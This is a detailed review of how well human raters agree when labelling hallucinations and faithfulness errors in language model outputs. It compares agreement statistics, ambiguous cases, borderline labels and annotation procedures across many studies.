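| English | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | – | 0.74 |

Turkish had the highest κ in the first dataset but the second lowest in the other, so these scores are not good evidence that errors are easier to label in some languages than in others. Each language had its own pair of raters, and the quality of the edits also differed by language. In Turkish and Hindi, the language model often produced ungrammatical sentences when it tried to insert relation errors.

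These raters had a much easier task than people who check real answers, because the original sentence showed them where the error was. Many of the edits are also absurd. In one English sentence about a companion of Muhammad, "had a brother, Utba, and at least two wives" became "won a Nobel Prize for Physics". Assistants make errors like this, but most of their errors are less obvious.

κ was lower than one would expect for errors this easy to find. Raters can still disagree, mainly about the type of error and the grammar. Another English sentence changes the turning of the war's tide "against Japan" to "with Japan". The intended type is a relation error, but a rater could also choose 0 because the result is hardly English.

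Raters can disagree about whether a label proposed by someone else is correct. In *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, three raters checked the marked spans and types in 100 samples, using a scheme of 12 types. They accepted 80, 80 and 76 samples, and pairs of raters gave the same verdict on 66% to 76%. After correction for chance, agreement was low, with κ at about 0.25 for two of the pairs and 0.01 for the third. The raters in the third pair rejected 20 and 24 samples but had only five rejections in common, about as many as chance would produce. Each sample contained several marked spans on average, so a rater had many possible reasons to reject it.

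### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, for example by searching the web, running code or asking the user for help. An early mistake can lead to a wrong result many steps later, so raters have to find the step where the mistake happened. For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 records of agents at work, averaging 7.6 steps each. Ten raters with graduate training in AI decided whether each record contained a hallucination. If it did, they chose one of five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction or tool use) and named the responsible step.

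| Raw agreement | Overall | Lowest domain | Highest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination or not | 98.9% | 98.0% (science) | 100% (mathematics, general tasks) |
| Category | 81.9% | 74.3% (science) | 92.2% (tool use) |
| Responsible step | 77.9% | 69.2% (general tasks) | 85.4% (tool use) |

The 98.9% figure is almost no evidence of whether people can recognize hallucinations. In this study, a record contains a hallucination if the agent's final answer differs from the known correct answer. The raters had the correct answer, so they only had to compare the two.

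Agreement on the category, at 81.9%, is more informative. It corresponds to a κ of about 0.77 if chance agreement is estimated from how often each category occurs in the finished dataset. The sample was harder than usual, because Liu and colleagues removed every record on which four language models had agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step. But language models had also suggested an explanation for each error, which the raters then checked. Similar help raised agreement among the raters of summaries for *UniSumEval*, so it may have done so here.

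The category a rater chooses often depends on which step they identify as the error. In one record, the agent mixes up three regions in its first step and later passes the wrong values to a tool. A rater who notices only the faulty tool call would choose "tool use", while one who traces the error back would choose "planning". Under the guidelines, raters must choose the earliest step whose correction would have produced the right answer. This means imagining what the agent would have done after the correction, which may be why agreement on the step was the lowest of the three.

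*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of several agents working together on industrial tasks, is one of the few to report κ for each type separately. Between human raters and an LLM judge, a language model that assigns the same labels, κ was at least 0.595 for errors of scope, procedure and fact, and at most 0.211 for errors of logic and reference. The study attributes the low values to real ambiguity, arguing that two qualified people could also disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a wrong inference. This is plausible, but the model may instead be poor at recognizing these types. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a second human label for the same records.

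### Which figures can be compared?

The table groups the main results by whether they concern the presence or the type of an error. A dash means the study has no separate figure.

| Study | What raters had | Unit | Error or not | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Web search | Sentence | 75.1% | 60.3% |
| *FActScore* | Wikipedia | Claim | 88–96% | – |
| Rawte and colleagues | Prompt | Sentence | – | κ 0.78, 0.88 |
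| Dziri and colleagues | Source | Reply | α 0.7 | Given up after pilot |
| Niu and colleagues | Source | Response | 91.8% | – |
| *Real-World Summarization* | Source | Span | F1 0.28–0.34 | F1 0.11–0.20 |
| *HalluVerse25* | Original text | Sentence | – | κ 0.72–0.81 |
| *Halluverse-M3* | Original text | Answer or summary | – | κ 0.74–0.83 |
| *AgentHallu* | Correct answer, suggested explanation | Whole record | 98.9% | 81.9% |

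The fairest comparison is between the last two columns of the same row, because the same people rated the same texts. Agreement on type is lower than agreement on presence in all three studies that have both figures. For the hotel highlights, and probably for FAVABench, it could not have been higher than agreement on presence, since two raters can only agree on the type of an error that both have marked. The important figure is therefore how often the types match when both raters have found an error. This was 59% and 37% for the hotel highlights, around 60% for FAVABench if each student marked half the sentences, and roughly half for the news summaries that two linguists checked for Ramprasad's group. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a dataset for models that handle images and text, measures agreement on presence, type and span separately, so readers do not have to estimate such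 figures.

Niu's and Dziri's results are also reasonably comparable, because both groups of raters judged whole responses against a source. Niu's raters had a κ of about 0.83, and Dziri's had an α of 0.7. The gap is weak evidence that Niu's raters were more careful, because Dziri's raters had the additional label "generic", and conversational replies may be harder to judge than answers to factual questions.

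FActScore and FAVABench both test factuality without a supplied source text. Rater agreement was 88% to 96% in FActScore and 75.1% in FAVABench, but the tasks differed in too many ways to compare the raters using these figures. FActScore's raters were given separate claims about people's lives and checked them against one encyclopedia. FAVABench's student raters read whole answers on many subjects, searched the web and had to decide whether opinions counted as errors.

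The least fair comparison is between agreement on inserted errors and agreement on natural ones, even where the categories have the same names. HalluVerse25 and FAVABench share definitions of entity, relation and sentence errors. A κ of 0.75 for the English sentences in HalluVerse25 shows that people can usually apply those definitions when the correct sentence is next to the wrong one. It doesn't show that they would find the same errors in an assistant's answer, or could tell them apart from invented and unverifiable claims. To test that, the same raters would have to label natural answers twice, once with a corrected version beside them and once without.

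## On which cases do careful raters still split?

Careless raters cause only some of the disagreement in these studies. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers judged whether sections of Wikipedia articles supported short claims, refuted them or did neither. The workers had to pass a quiz and a manual review of their first 100 tasks. The researchers then kept checking samples of the work, and only about 3% of the tasks they reviewed broke the guidelines. Even so, the workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's κ, was just 0.36.

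Careful raters still split when connecting a statement to the source takes outside knowledge, because they have no agreed limit on its use. They also split when a statement has more than one reasonable reading.

### Knowledge that the source leaves out

Careful raters can disagree about a summary that relies on knowledge outside the source, and most guidelines don't specify which rater is right. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. The source says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person "to wear a green jacket" in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A language model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A rater who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will read the two statements as equivalent. A rater who doesn't know this will see six tournament wins in the summary but only clothing in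 the source.

In a football example from Seo, Han and colleagues' *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the rater's judgment depends on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United.

The AIS ("Attributable to Identified Sources") framework, which Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023, handles such cases by counting a statement as attributable if a "generic hearer" would agree that it holds according to the source. This gives raters a reason to set their specialist knowledge aside, but they still have to guess what a generic hearer knows. Ding and colleagues object that real raters differ in cultural background and expertise. Someone who grew up watching golf may assume that everybody knows about the jacket.

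Another option is to forbid outside knowledge altogether. Thorne and colleagues did this, but their κ was 0.36, which suggests that a ban is not enough. Their workers split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 sections, but between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248, so their disagreements were usually about whether the text contained enough information to settle the claim. A ban on outside knowledge, like Maynez's definition of hallucination, does not specify how much raters may infer from the text.

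Some workers probably also overlooked evidence. Agreement (κ) was 0.52 for the opening sections of articles and lower for later ones, where relevant information was sparser. Differences in how common each label was may explain part of that gap.

### Sentences with two readings

Other disputes come from ambiguous wording in the output. In another example from Ding and colleagues, the source describes a factory planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. The plan provoked a backlash in 2007, and the local government moved the factory to a more remote site. The summary says that the plant was relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the relocation, because the source doesn't date the move.

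Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, found a similar problem in a summary of a speech by Angela Merkel. The summary says the speech came after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source mentions Brexit but no comments by Trump about it. The sentence is faithful only if Brexit is read as a separate event that preceded the speech, rather than as a subject of Trump's comments.

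Short claims can also be too vague to have a single correct label. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the UK and false in the US. In Thorne's dataset, 15% of claims had at least one section that supported them and another that refuted them.

To find out how common ambiguity is, Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists check 770 sentences from summaries of meetings. They called a sentence ambiguous if it had several correct interpretations, given the source, that led to opposite verdicts on faithfulness. The finished dataset has 131 ambiguous sentences, or 17%. The linguists also chose among 16 types of ambiguity, most of them in three groups:

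- **Implicit reasoning** (29%): the sentence draws a conclusion that a rater cannot trace directly to the source.
- **Meaning** (29%): the sentence is vague, has several grammatical structures, or uses a broader or narrower term than the source, such as "fishing boat" for "converted trawler".
- **Context** (34%): the sentence takes something from the source out of its context or merges separate points.

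The linguists often disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous at all, with a κ of about 0.40. If each marked around 17% of the sentences as ambiguous, this means that each marked only about half of the sentences the other did. Two experts then reviewed both linguists' answers and made the final decisions, for which Koupaee and colleagues report a κ of 0.73. They take the increase as evidence that adjudication improves quality. It may, but the experts had already seen the linguists' answers, so 0.73 does not measure independent agreement.

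### How many labels are in doubt?

Seo and colleagues searched for faulty labels in 1,749 statements from 14 existing datasets. Each statement came with a source and a human label of "attributable" or "not attributable". The researchers had four language models label every statement, and kept those where at least one model's label differed from the human one and three further automated checks found no fault in that model's reasoning. That left 344 suspect statements.

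Five of the researchers inspected these statements, with two assigned to each. They read the model's argument and judged whether it was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

| Conclusion | Statements | Share of the 344 | Share of the 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Original label wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The two people agreed 52.4% of the time before they rechecked many of the disputed cases for mistakes. Seo and colleagues do not say whether this figure covers one question or both, which matters because random answers would match 50% of the time on one yes-or-no question but only 25% on two. The researchers had selected these statements because the labels looked doubtful, so the figure does not estimate how often people agree on ordinary statements.

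The shares of the whole sample also need caution, and Seo and colleagues warn against applying them to the original datasets. A language model had already discarded around 42% of candidate statements as ambiguous or impossible to verify. The researchers had also balanced the two labels, and nobody inspected the other 1,405 statements. The share of ambiguous statements in those datasets could well be higher than 9.1%.

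On the other hand, the threshold for "ambiguous" was low. Unless the recheck revealed a mistake, a statement counted as ambiguous if even one of the two people found it debatable. Both people had also just read a plausible argument, usually against the existing label, which may have led them to doubt more labels.

Seo and colleagues attribute 20% of the ambiguous cases to outside knowledge, 30% to language, 38% to context and 10% to numbers, such as whether "1,000" is an acceptable version of "1,000.3". In a contextual case, a statement might give someone's full name when the source gives only part of it. This is hard to distinguish from a case of outside knowledge, because a rater who knows the person may not notice that part of the name is missing from the source. Ding and colleagues think the four types reduce to two, one about outside knowledge and one about language.

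### Labels for borderline cases

Some datasets have separate labels for cases like these. *FaithBench* contains 660 summaries by ten language models, mostly chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. The 11 raters were machine learning engineers and graduate students, and most were specialists in hallucination detection. They marked suspect spans and chose a label for each:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that is not benign.
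- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would find it acceptable or welcome.
- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, because people may classify it differently.

A summary could contain several spans with different labels, so before calculating agreement, the researchers kept only the worst label each rater had used in each summary. From best to worst, the labels were consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted. A summary with one benign span and one unwanted span therefore counted as "unwanted".

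| Labels compared | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|
| Consistent; unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign; unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign; questionable; unwanted | 0.58 |

The first two comparisons apparently exclude any label they do not name, so the three values cover different sets of judgements. Still, one would expect this pattern if raters disagreed most about borderline cases. The paper gives no separate α for "benign" or "questionable", although it describes agreement on both as low.

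Giving each summary its worst label also hides some disagreements and exaggerates others. Suppose two raters mark a date as unwanted, but only one marks another phrase as benign. The summary counts as "unwanted" for both, so their disagreement about the phrase disappears. But if only one of them notices the wrong date, and neither marks anything else, their ratings of the summary fall at opposite ends of the scale because of a single span.

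The α values also appear to measure agreement after discussion. Raters first worked alone, then met to resolve their differences, though they could keep a label they were confident about. First-round agreement was sometimes as low as zero, so even specialists may agree very little on hard summaries until they have heard each other's reasons.

Ding and colleagues argue that the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently. To apply "benign", a rater has to predict what a reader would welcome, and to apply "questionable", what other raters would say. They also list four FaithBench labels they consider mistakes.

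| Statement in the summary | What the source says | FaithBench raters | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortlist is for the 2014 Booker Prize. | It is the prize's 46th year. | All "consistent" | Needs outside knowledge |
| Turkey says a jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. | Turkey says it ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". | All "unwanted" | Ambiguous |
| A plant's last explosion was in July 2013. | There was an explosion in July 2013. | Two of three "questionable" | Needs outside knowledge |
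| A golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one. | All the players together tied it with five. | One of four "benign", two "questionable" | Fabricated |

The last row best supports their criticism, because the statement is wrong and three of the four raters chose a borderline label. The row about the jet is less convincing, because "its airspace" most naturally means Turkey's and the raters' unanimous verdict is therefore easy to defend.

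### A stricter set of definitions

Ding and colleagues replaced these labels with a decision tree for their own dataset, VeriGray. The rater first decides whether the sentence states any fact and, if it does, whether the source implies or contradicts it. If the source does neither, the rater searches the web for knowledge that, combined with the source, would support the sentence, and must cite the page where they find it.

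In the definitions below, D is the source, E is outside knowledge and s is the sentence. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and ¬s means that s is false.

| Class | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of each event, relation or state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly Supported | D ⊨ s, but not explicitly | 13% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | about 3% |
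| Out-Dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | 9% |
| Fabricated | D does not imply s or ¬s, and D and E together do not imply s | 12% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s lead to different classes | under 1% |

The shares refer to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, and the few remaining sentences state no facts. The summary about the green jacket is Out-Dependent. The sentence about the factory is Ambiguous because it is supported under one reading and fabricated under the other.

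Borderline sentences can outnumber clear errors. In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were contradicting or fabricated, and another 16% were borderline (Out-Dependent or Ambiguous). GPT-5's error rate on these texts is therefore 6% if borderline sentences are acceptable and 22% if they count as errors.

The definitions are more precise than FaithBench's, but they still require some judgement. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from E, since anyone who reads the source needs it. A rater could argue that "wearing a green jacket" is golfers' language for winning the Masters, which would make the summary Implicitly Supported. The class also covers both sentences that interpret the source using outside knowledge and true additions that have little to do with the source, much like Cao and Wang's "world knowledge" label.

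Ding and colleagues report no agreement figure, so it is unknown whether the stricter definitions improve agreement. They write that two graduate students evaluated each sentence, but they describe the second student as reviewing existing labels, so the two evaluations were probably not independent.

Five language models then checked all the labels except Out-Dependent and Ambiguous, and the students reconsidered any label that a model disputed. This last check could move sentences into the two borderline classes but not out of them, so it may have slightly inflated their shares.

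The share of "ambiguous" sentences also depends heavily on the definition. It was under 1% in VeriGray and 17% in the meeting summaries. The texts were different, but Koupaee and colleagues also used a broader definition that included vague wording and implicit reasoning. Ding's scheme would put much of this in other classes.

### Tighter rules, extra labels or the full spread

Researchers can handle disputed cases by writing tighter rules that force every case into an existing label, adding a label for borderline cases, or publishing all the raters' judgements without merging them.

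Tighter rules are the easiest option. Each item keeps a single label, and readers know exactly what counts as an error. For the sentence about the factory, a guideline might require raters to accept any sentence with at least one supported reading, or to reject any sentence with an unsupported one. Raters would probably agree closely under either rule, but the two rules would produce opposite labels. Under a strict ban on outside knowledge, raters would mark the green jacket summary as an error, although it is correct and many readers would find it helpful. Some automated judges also penalize true additions.

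If raters can give borderline cases their own label, they don't have to force a decision, and readers can choose how to count those cases. That choice can change how models rank. In FaithBench, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had an unwanted hallucination, which put it fourth among the ten models. When questionable and benign hallucinations also count, the figure rises to 84% and it ties for seventh.

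Each new label also creates new boundaries for raters to disagree about. A rater who once decided only whether a sentence was faithful must now also decide whether it is clear enough to judge. The linguists' κ of 0.40 suggests this question can be as hard as the original one. Raters may also use a label such as "questionable" to avoid difficult decisions.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues for keeping the full spread of raters' judgements. Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the raters cannot all be right. A majority vote gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous verdict, so it discards information about which items are hard. Plank therefore asks researchers to publish each rater's labels, even if only for part of a dataset, along with details such as how the raters worked and the reasons they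 gave.

Merging raters' judgements can remove signs of disagreement. In 2021, Thorne and colleagues collected five judgements for every section with relevant evidence, merged them with MACE and dropped the 5% of labels with the most uncertainty. In 2024, Glockner and colleagues published a later version of the dataset, AmbiFC, which keeps the spread of judgements for models to predict. According to Ding and colleagues, however, AmbiFC only addresses ambiguity in language, not disputes about outside knowledge.

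Estimating reliably how raters split on a sentence requires many raters. Suppose 60% of all qualified people would accept a sentence. A majority of three raters chosen at random would still reject it about 35% of the time. To estimate the 60% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers would need around 90 raters for that sentence alone. Few projects can afford this for thousands of sentences, so they would have to label fewer sentences or accept rough estimates. Plank lists the right balance between items and raters as an open question.

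A spread of ratings also does not show why raters disagreed. A 60–40 split on the green jacket sentence might mean that 40% of the raters did not know about the custom, that they knew but thought the rules forbade using it, or that they read too quickly. Plank acknowledges that separating mistakes from genuine variation is still unsolved. Written reasons would help, and so would information about the raters, because golf fans would split differently from people who never watch the sport.

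A spread of judgements is awkward to use when someone needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a system should show a summary to a user. Plank notes that most papers on learning from varied labels still test their methods against a single "correct" one. The need for a single label is less of an obstacle to publishing the individual judgements, since anyone who has them can take a majority vote. Publishing only the majority label loses the individual judgements for everyone who uses the dataset.

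## How much do agreement figures depend on the annotation procedure?

Studies of agreement usually differ in their texts, raters and definitions, so comparing them can't show how much the procedure matters. A few teams have kept the texts and the question the same and changed only how raters give their answers, and the agreement figures changed a lot. In one study, the procedure with the highest agreement missed the most errors.

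### Rating each summary or choosing the best and worst

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, took 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles and 100 BBC articles, each with summaries by four computer systems. In one task, crowd workers rated each summary's consistency with its article from 1 to 5. In another, called best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least consistent of the four summaries. The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which workers scored the gap between their two choices. Three workers judged each summary.

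The study uses Krippendorff's α to measure how well the workers agreed on individual summaries, and split-half reliability to measure how well they agreed on the systems. To calculate split-half reliability, the researchers divided the judgements into two groups, scored the systems separately in each group and correlated the two sets of scores.

| | α, CNN/Daily Mail | Split-half, CNN/Daily Mail | α, BBC | Split-half, BBC |
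|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Choosing the best and worst helped most on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where many ratings were 4 or 5. Tang and colleagues suggest that a worker who could have given two similar summaries a 5 had to look for a difference between them. But a worker has to name a worst summary even if all four are faithful, and the best of four may still contain a hallucination, so the choices don't measure how often a system hallucinates.

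The workers were not very consistent with themselves either. When 43 of them repeated their tasks a week later, their ratings on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92 points, compared with an average difference of 1.6 between two ratings picked at random from the scale.

In the same study, the three workers did not all give the same answer for 88% of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles on the five-point scale, and for 75% with best-worst scaling. Much of that gap arises because best-worst scaling allows only three answers (best, worst or neither), and three workers choosing at random would differ on 84% of summaries. On the ten-point scale, the study's workers differed on 96% of summaries, yet α was higher than on the five-point scale, probably because α can give less weight to small differences in score.

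### Why a ranking can be stable when the labels are not

The five-point ratings of BBC summaries have an α of 0.22 and a split-half reliability of 0.93. A paper could give a very different impression of these ratings depending on which figure it reported.

The difference comes from averaging. Each system received 300 ratings, three for each of 100 summaries, so each half has 150 ratings per system. If each system's ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, chance would typically shift the difference between two systems' averages in each half by about 0.14 points. For the BBC articles, the best and worst systems were 0.64 points apart, so their order would almost always be the same in both halves. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, they were only 0.16 points apart, so their order could easily differ between the halves.

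The 0.93 correlation is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it comes from only four systems. One of them, BERTSUM, scored far below the rest on the BBC articles, while the other three were within 0.14 points of one another. A correlation can be high simply because one system scores much lower than the others in both halves. On the ten-point scale, the second and third systems swapped ranks.

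Tang and colleagues argue that agreement on systems matters more than agreement on individual items, since the usual purpose of an evaluation is to find the best system. That holds for a leaderboard, but a dataset for training or testing hallucination detectors needs a reliable label on every item. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between raters. If all raters tend to overlook hallucinations in fluent prose, both halves of the ratings will agree but overrate the most fluent system.

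### Judging whole summaries or single clauses

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rating smaller units helps with long summaries. Its 120 summaries covered science fiction stories and biomedical articles and averaged over 200 words. Three raters gave each summary an overall faithfulness score. Three raters also judged every clause as faithful or not, and the share of faithful clauses became the summary's score.

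| Standard deviation between raters, on a 100-point scale | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The clause-based scores were closer together than the overall scores in every group. Krishna and colleagues count this as higher agreement, but raters can give similar scores without agreeing on which clauses to flag. Three raters who each flag five of a summary's 25 clauses will all give it a score of 80, even if no two flag the same clause. The two procedures also used partly different raters. For the stories, the overall scores came from an earlier study whose raters had helped create the dataset.

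Both procedures ranked the systems in the same order, so clause-by-clause judgements mainly made the estimates more precise. They take longer, but raters may not need to judge every clause. Scores based on a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89, although the raters' scores varied more.

### Marking errors or correcting them

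Raters who mark spans can find the same error and still disagree about where it begins and ends. This is a problem for Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of questions and language models' answers in 14 languages that Vázquez and colleagues built for a 2025 competition. Raters could consult Wikipedia and marked the hallucinated spans in each answer. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, the organizers gave a span a "soft" label if at least one rater marked it and a "hard" label if more than half did.

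Mu-SHROOM measures overlap with intersection over union, which is the number of characters in both sets of marks divided by the number in either. Suppose an answer contains a wrong year, and one rater marks "1993" while another marks "in the spring of 1993". Both found the error, but only four of the 21 marked characters overlap, so the score is 0.19. If the answer is 200 characters long and they marked nothing else, they gave the same label to 91.5% of its characters. This percentage is much higher because it counts the 179 characters that neither rater marked, which intersection over union ignores.

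*Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists other problems with the spans. For the same error, some raters mark only a noun, while others mark the full phrase or the whole sentence. In one answer from the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, the final label covers two of the three characters in the word for "producer". The same answer later becomes nonsense about "18% white" and "1% blondes", where the label covers some percent signs and brackets but not others.

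Liu and colleagues therefore asked 40 people to correct 150 of the Chinese answers instead of marking them. Each participant rewrote 15 answers using either Google or GPT-4o, and was told to keep the original structure and style where possible. Four people rewrote each answer. The researchers treated every token (a small piece of text) that a participant deleted as a hallucination and compared the deletions with the original spans.

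| Share of raters who had to agree | Tokens marked as spans, per answer | Tokens deleted in rewriting, per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Participants identified more text as wrong at every threshold when they rewrote answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that participants found more hallucinations, but the table counts tokens, not errors, and a correction can remove text that is not itself false. In their example, an answer names *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as the first film directed by David Sandberg and adds that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant changed the film to the correct one, *Lights Out*, and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, and the sentence had to be deleted only because the answer was now about another film.

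Agreement was also higher for rewriting than for span marking. Liu and colleagues report an average of 79.6% for rewriting, but use 0.756 when comparing it with span marking, which scored 0.462. They don't explain why the two rewriting figures differ. All three figures are raw agreement between pairs of raters, calculated token by token. Liu and colleagues call the measure a binary version of Fleiss's κ, but it doesn't correct for chance. For the 79.6% figure, chance-corrected κ would be about 0.59 if raters deleted half of the text, and lower if they deleted more or less than half.

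The span figure is surprisingly low, since raters who tossed a coin would reach about 0.5. This could happen if some raters marked most of an answer while others marked only a few words, or if the calculation left out text that nobody had marked.

The two groups differed in more than their task. The span raters used Wikipedia instead of Google or GPT-4o, and up to six of them rated each answer, which makes unanimity harder to reach than with four. A cleaner test would randomly assign people from one pool to either mark or rewrite the same answers with the same search tool.

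Participants still disagree on some cases when they rewrite answers. The answer about "18% white" lists films by the director Andrei Konchalovsky but writes his name with different Chinese characters from those in the question. Some participants corrected the name and others left it alone, but they all removed the nonsense, which some of the span raters had not marked.

### Three ways to check the same stories

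High agreement is less reassuring if all the raters overlook the same errors. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, had language models summarize 32 short stories from Reddit and checked the resulting 96 summaries in three ways:

- **Sentence by sentence.** Three freelancers from the platform Upwork judged every sentence and explained each error. A summary was unfaithful if at least two of them flagged the same sentence.
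- **Expert discussion.** Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they had a shared verdict.
- **Suggested errors.** Three other freelancers read a list of possible errors written by GPT-4, responded to each one and then judged the summary as a whole.

The researchers then combined the results by accepting every summary marked unfaithful in the first two procedures and reviewing the findings from the third to remove false alarms. This left 60 unfaithful summaries.

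| | Fleiss's κ | Found, of 60 | Found by no other procedure | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 2 | None by definition |
| Expert discussion | 0.27 | 43 | 4 | None by definition |
| Suggested errors | 0.23 | 50 | 6 | 15 |

The sentence raters missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries despite a κ of 0.85, which would normally be taken as proof of good labels. They mostly agreed on which sentences were faithful, but some of those sentences contained errors. They may have missed more than 25, because the 60 don't include summaries whose errors all three procedures overlooked.

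The κ values are not directly comparable because the first is for sentences and the other two are for whole summaries. The experts' κ is for their labels before discussion, when all three agreed on only 46% of summaries. After discussion they agreed on everything, as the procedure required.

Raters using each procedure found some errors that the others missed. Only the sentence raters noticed that a summary switched pronouns for a male narrator. Only the experts objected to a summary's phrase "a small terrier named Tomorrow". In the story, a girl tells the dog "I'll see you tomorrow" and the dog takes the word for its name. Only the raters with suggestions caught a summary in which a gay man turns a woman down and calls her a Karen, when his husband calls her that in the story. These details are easy to skip, whereas the errors that raters caught under every procedure tended to concern the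 main events.

GPT-4's suggestions helped raters find more errors but also misled them. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father through the narrator, who suffers for it. The summary called the narrator a victim of the curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was an error, and the raters wrongly accepted the suggestion. Subbiah and colleagues therefore recommend lists of suggested errors when the aim is to miss as few errors as possible, provided that someone checks the results.

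### Expertise, training and checking tools

The choice of raters alone can change the apparent quality of a system. Before the main study, Subbiah and colleagues gave the same summaries to four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and four Upwork workers, and counted a summary as faithful if at least three of the four accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers passed 64%. The researchers give 45% as their own figure, although the counts in their tables give 55%. Workers who accept nearly everything will have high raw agreement, so a team that used only Mechanical Turk might not have noticed the problem.

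Technical expertise did not help in the rewriting study. Participants with a background in computer science deleted about 3,250 tokens each, compared with about 4,070 for the others, who were mostly from the humanities. Liu and colleagues suggest that the humanities participants knew more about the history and art in the questions. Describing raters as "experts" therefore requires care, since their expertise may be in the subject, in language or in research on hallucinations.

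Discussion among raters usually raises agreement, but its effect should be tested on texts they have not discussed. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checked facts in machine-written medical conclusions, discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. When they then labelled eight new conclusions, κ and AC1 rose by about 0.11 to 0.17. In *FactPICO* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of medical trials, clearer instructions improved agreement over several rounds, but the raters still disagreed substantially about the patients and outcomes described. After a discussion, they independently labelled 15 more documents and agreed more on these than on the full set of 75. The later documents in both studies may have been easier, but these comparisons are still better evidence than a second rating of texts the raters have just discussed.

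Other procedures change the labels after agreement has been measured. In *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, κ for factual consistency was 0.42 on one set and 0.34 on the other. The researchers then read the raters' written explanations and removed errors they considered unfounded. The published labels are probably more accurate, but the κ values apply to the labels before this review. The review was meant to remove false alarms, not to find errors that the raters had missed.

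*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* started with two raters per sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and another two joined if fewer than three of the four agreed. This saves money on easy sentences, but nobody rechecks a sentence if the first two raters make the same mistake. It also gives the hardest sentences the most labels, so an agreement figure based on all labels would be lower than one based on the first two. After the first third of the data, the researchers dropped several raters whom a statistical model had identified as weak. The model judges raters largely by how well they match the others, so dropping the ones it identifies as weak tends to raise agreement even when they were right.

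Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, isolated the effect of checking tools. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with high-quality human labels. Separate groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's verdict had low confidence.

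Workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Workers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts were much more accurate (up to 86%) when the fact-checker was right, but less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. The experiment measured accuracy, not agreement, but it shows how a tool could raise agreement without improving the labels, because several raters may accept the same wrong verdict. This supports the doubts about UniSumEval, whose raters agreed much more once they could see a model's verdict.

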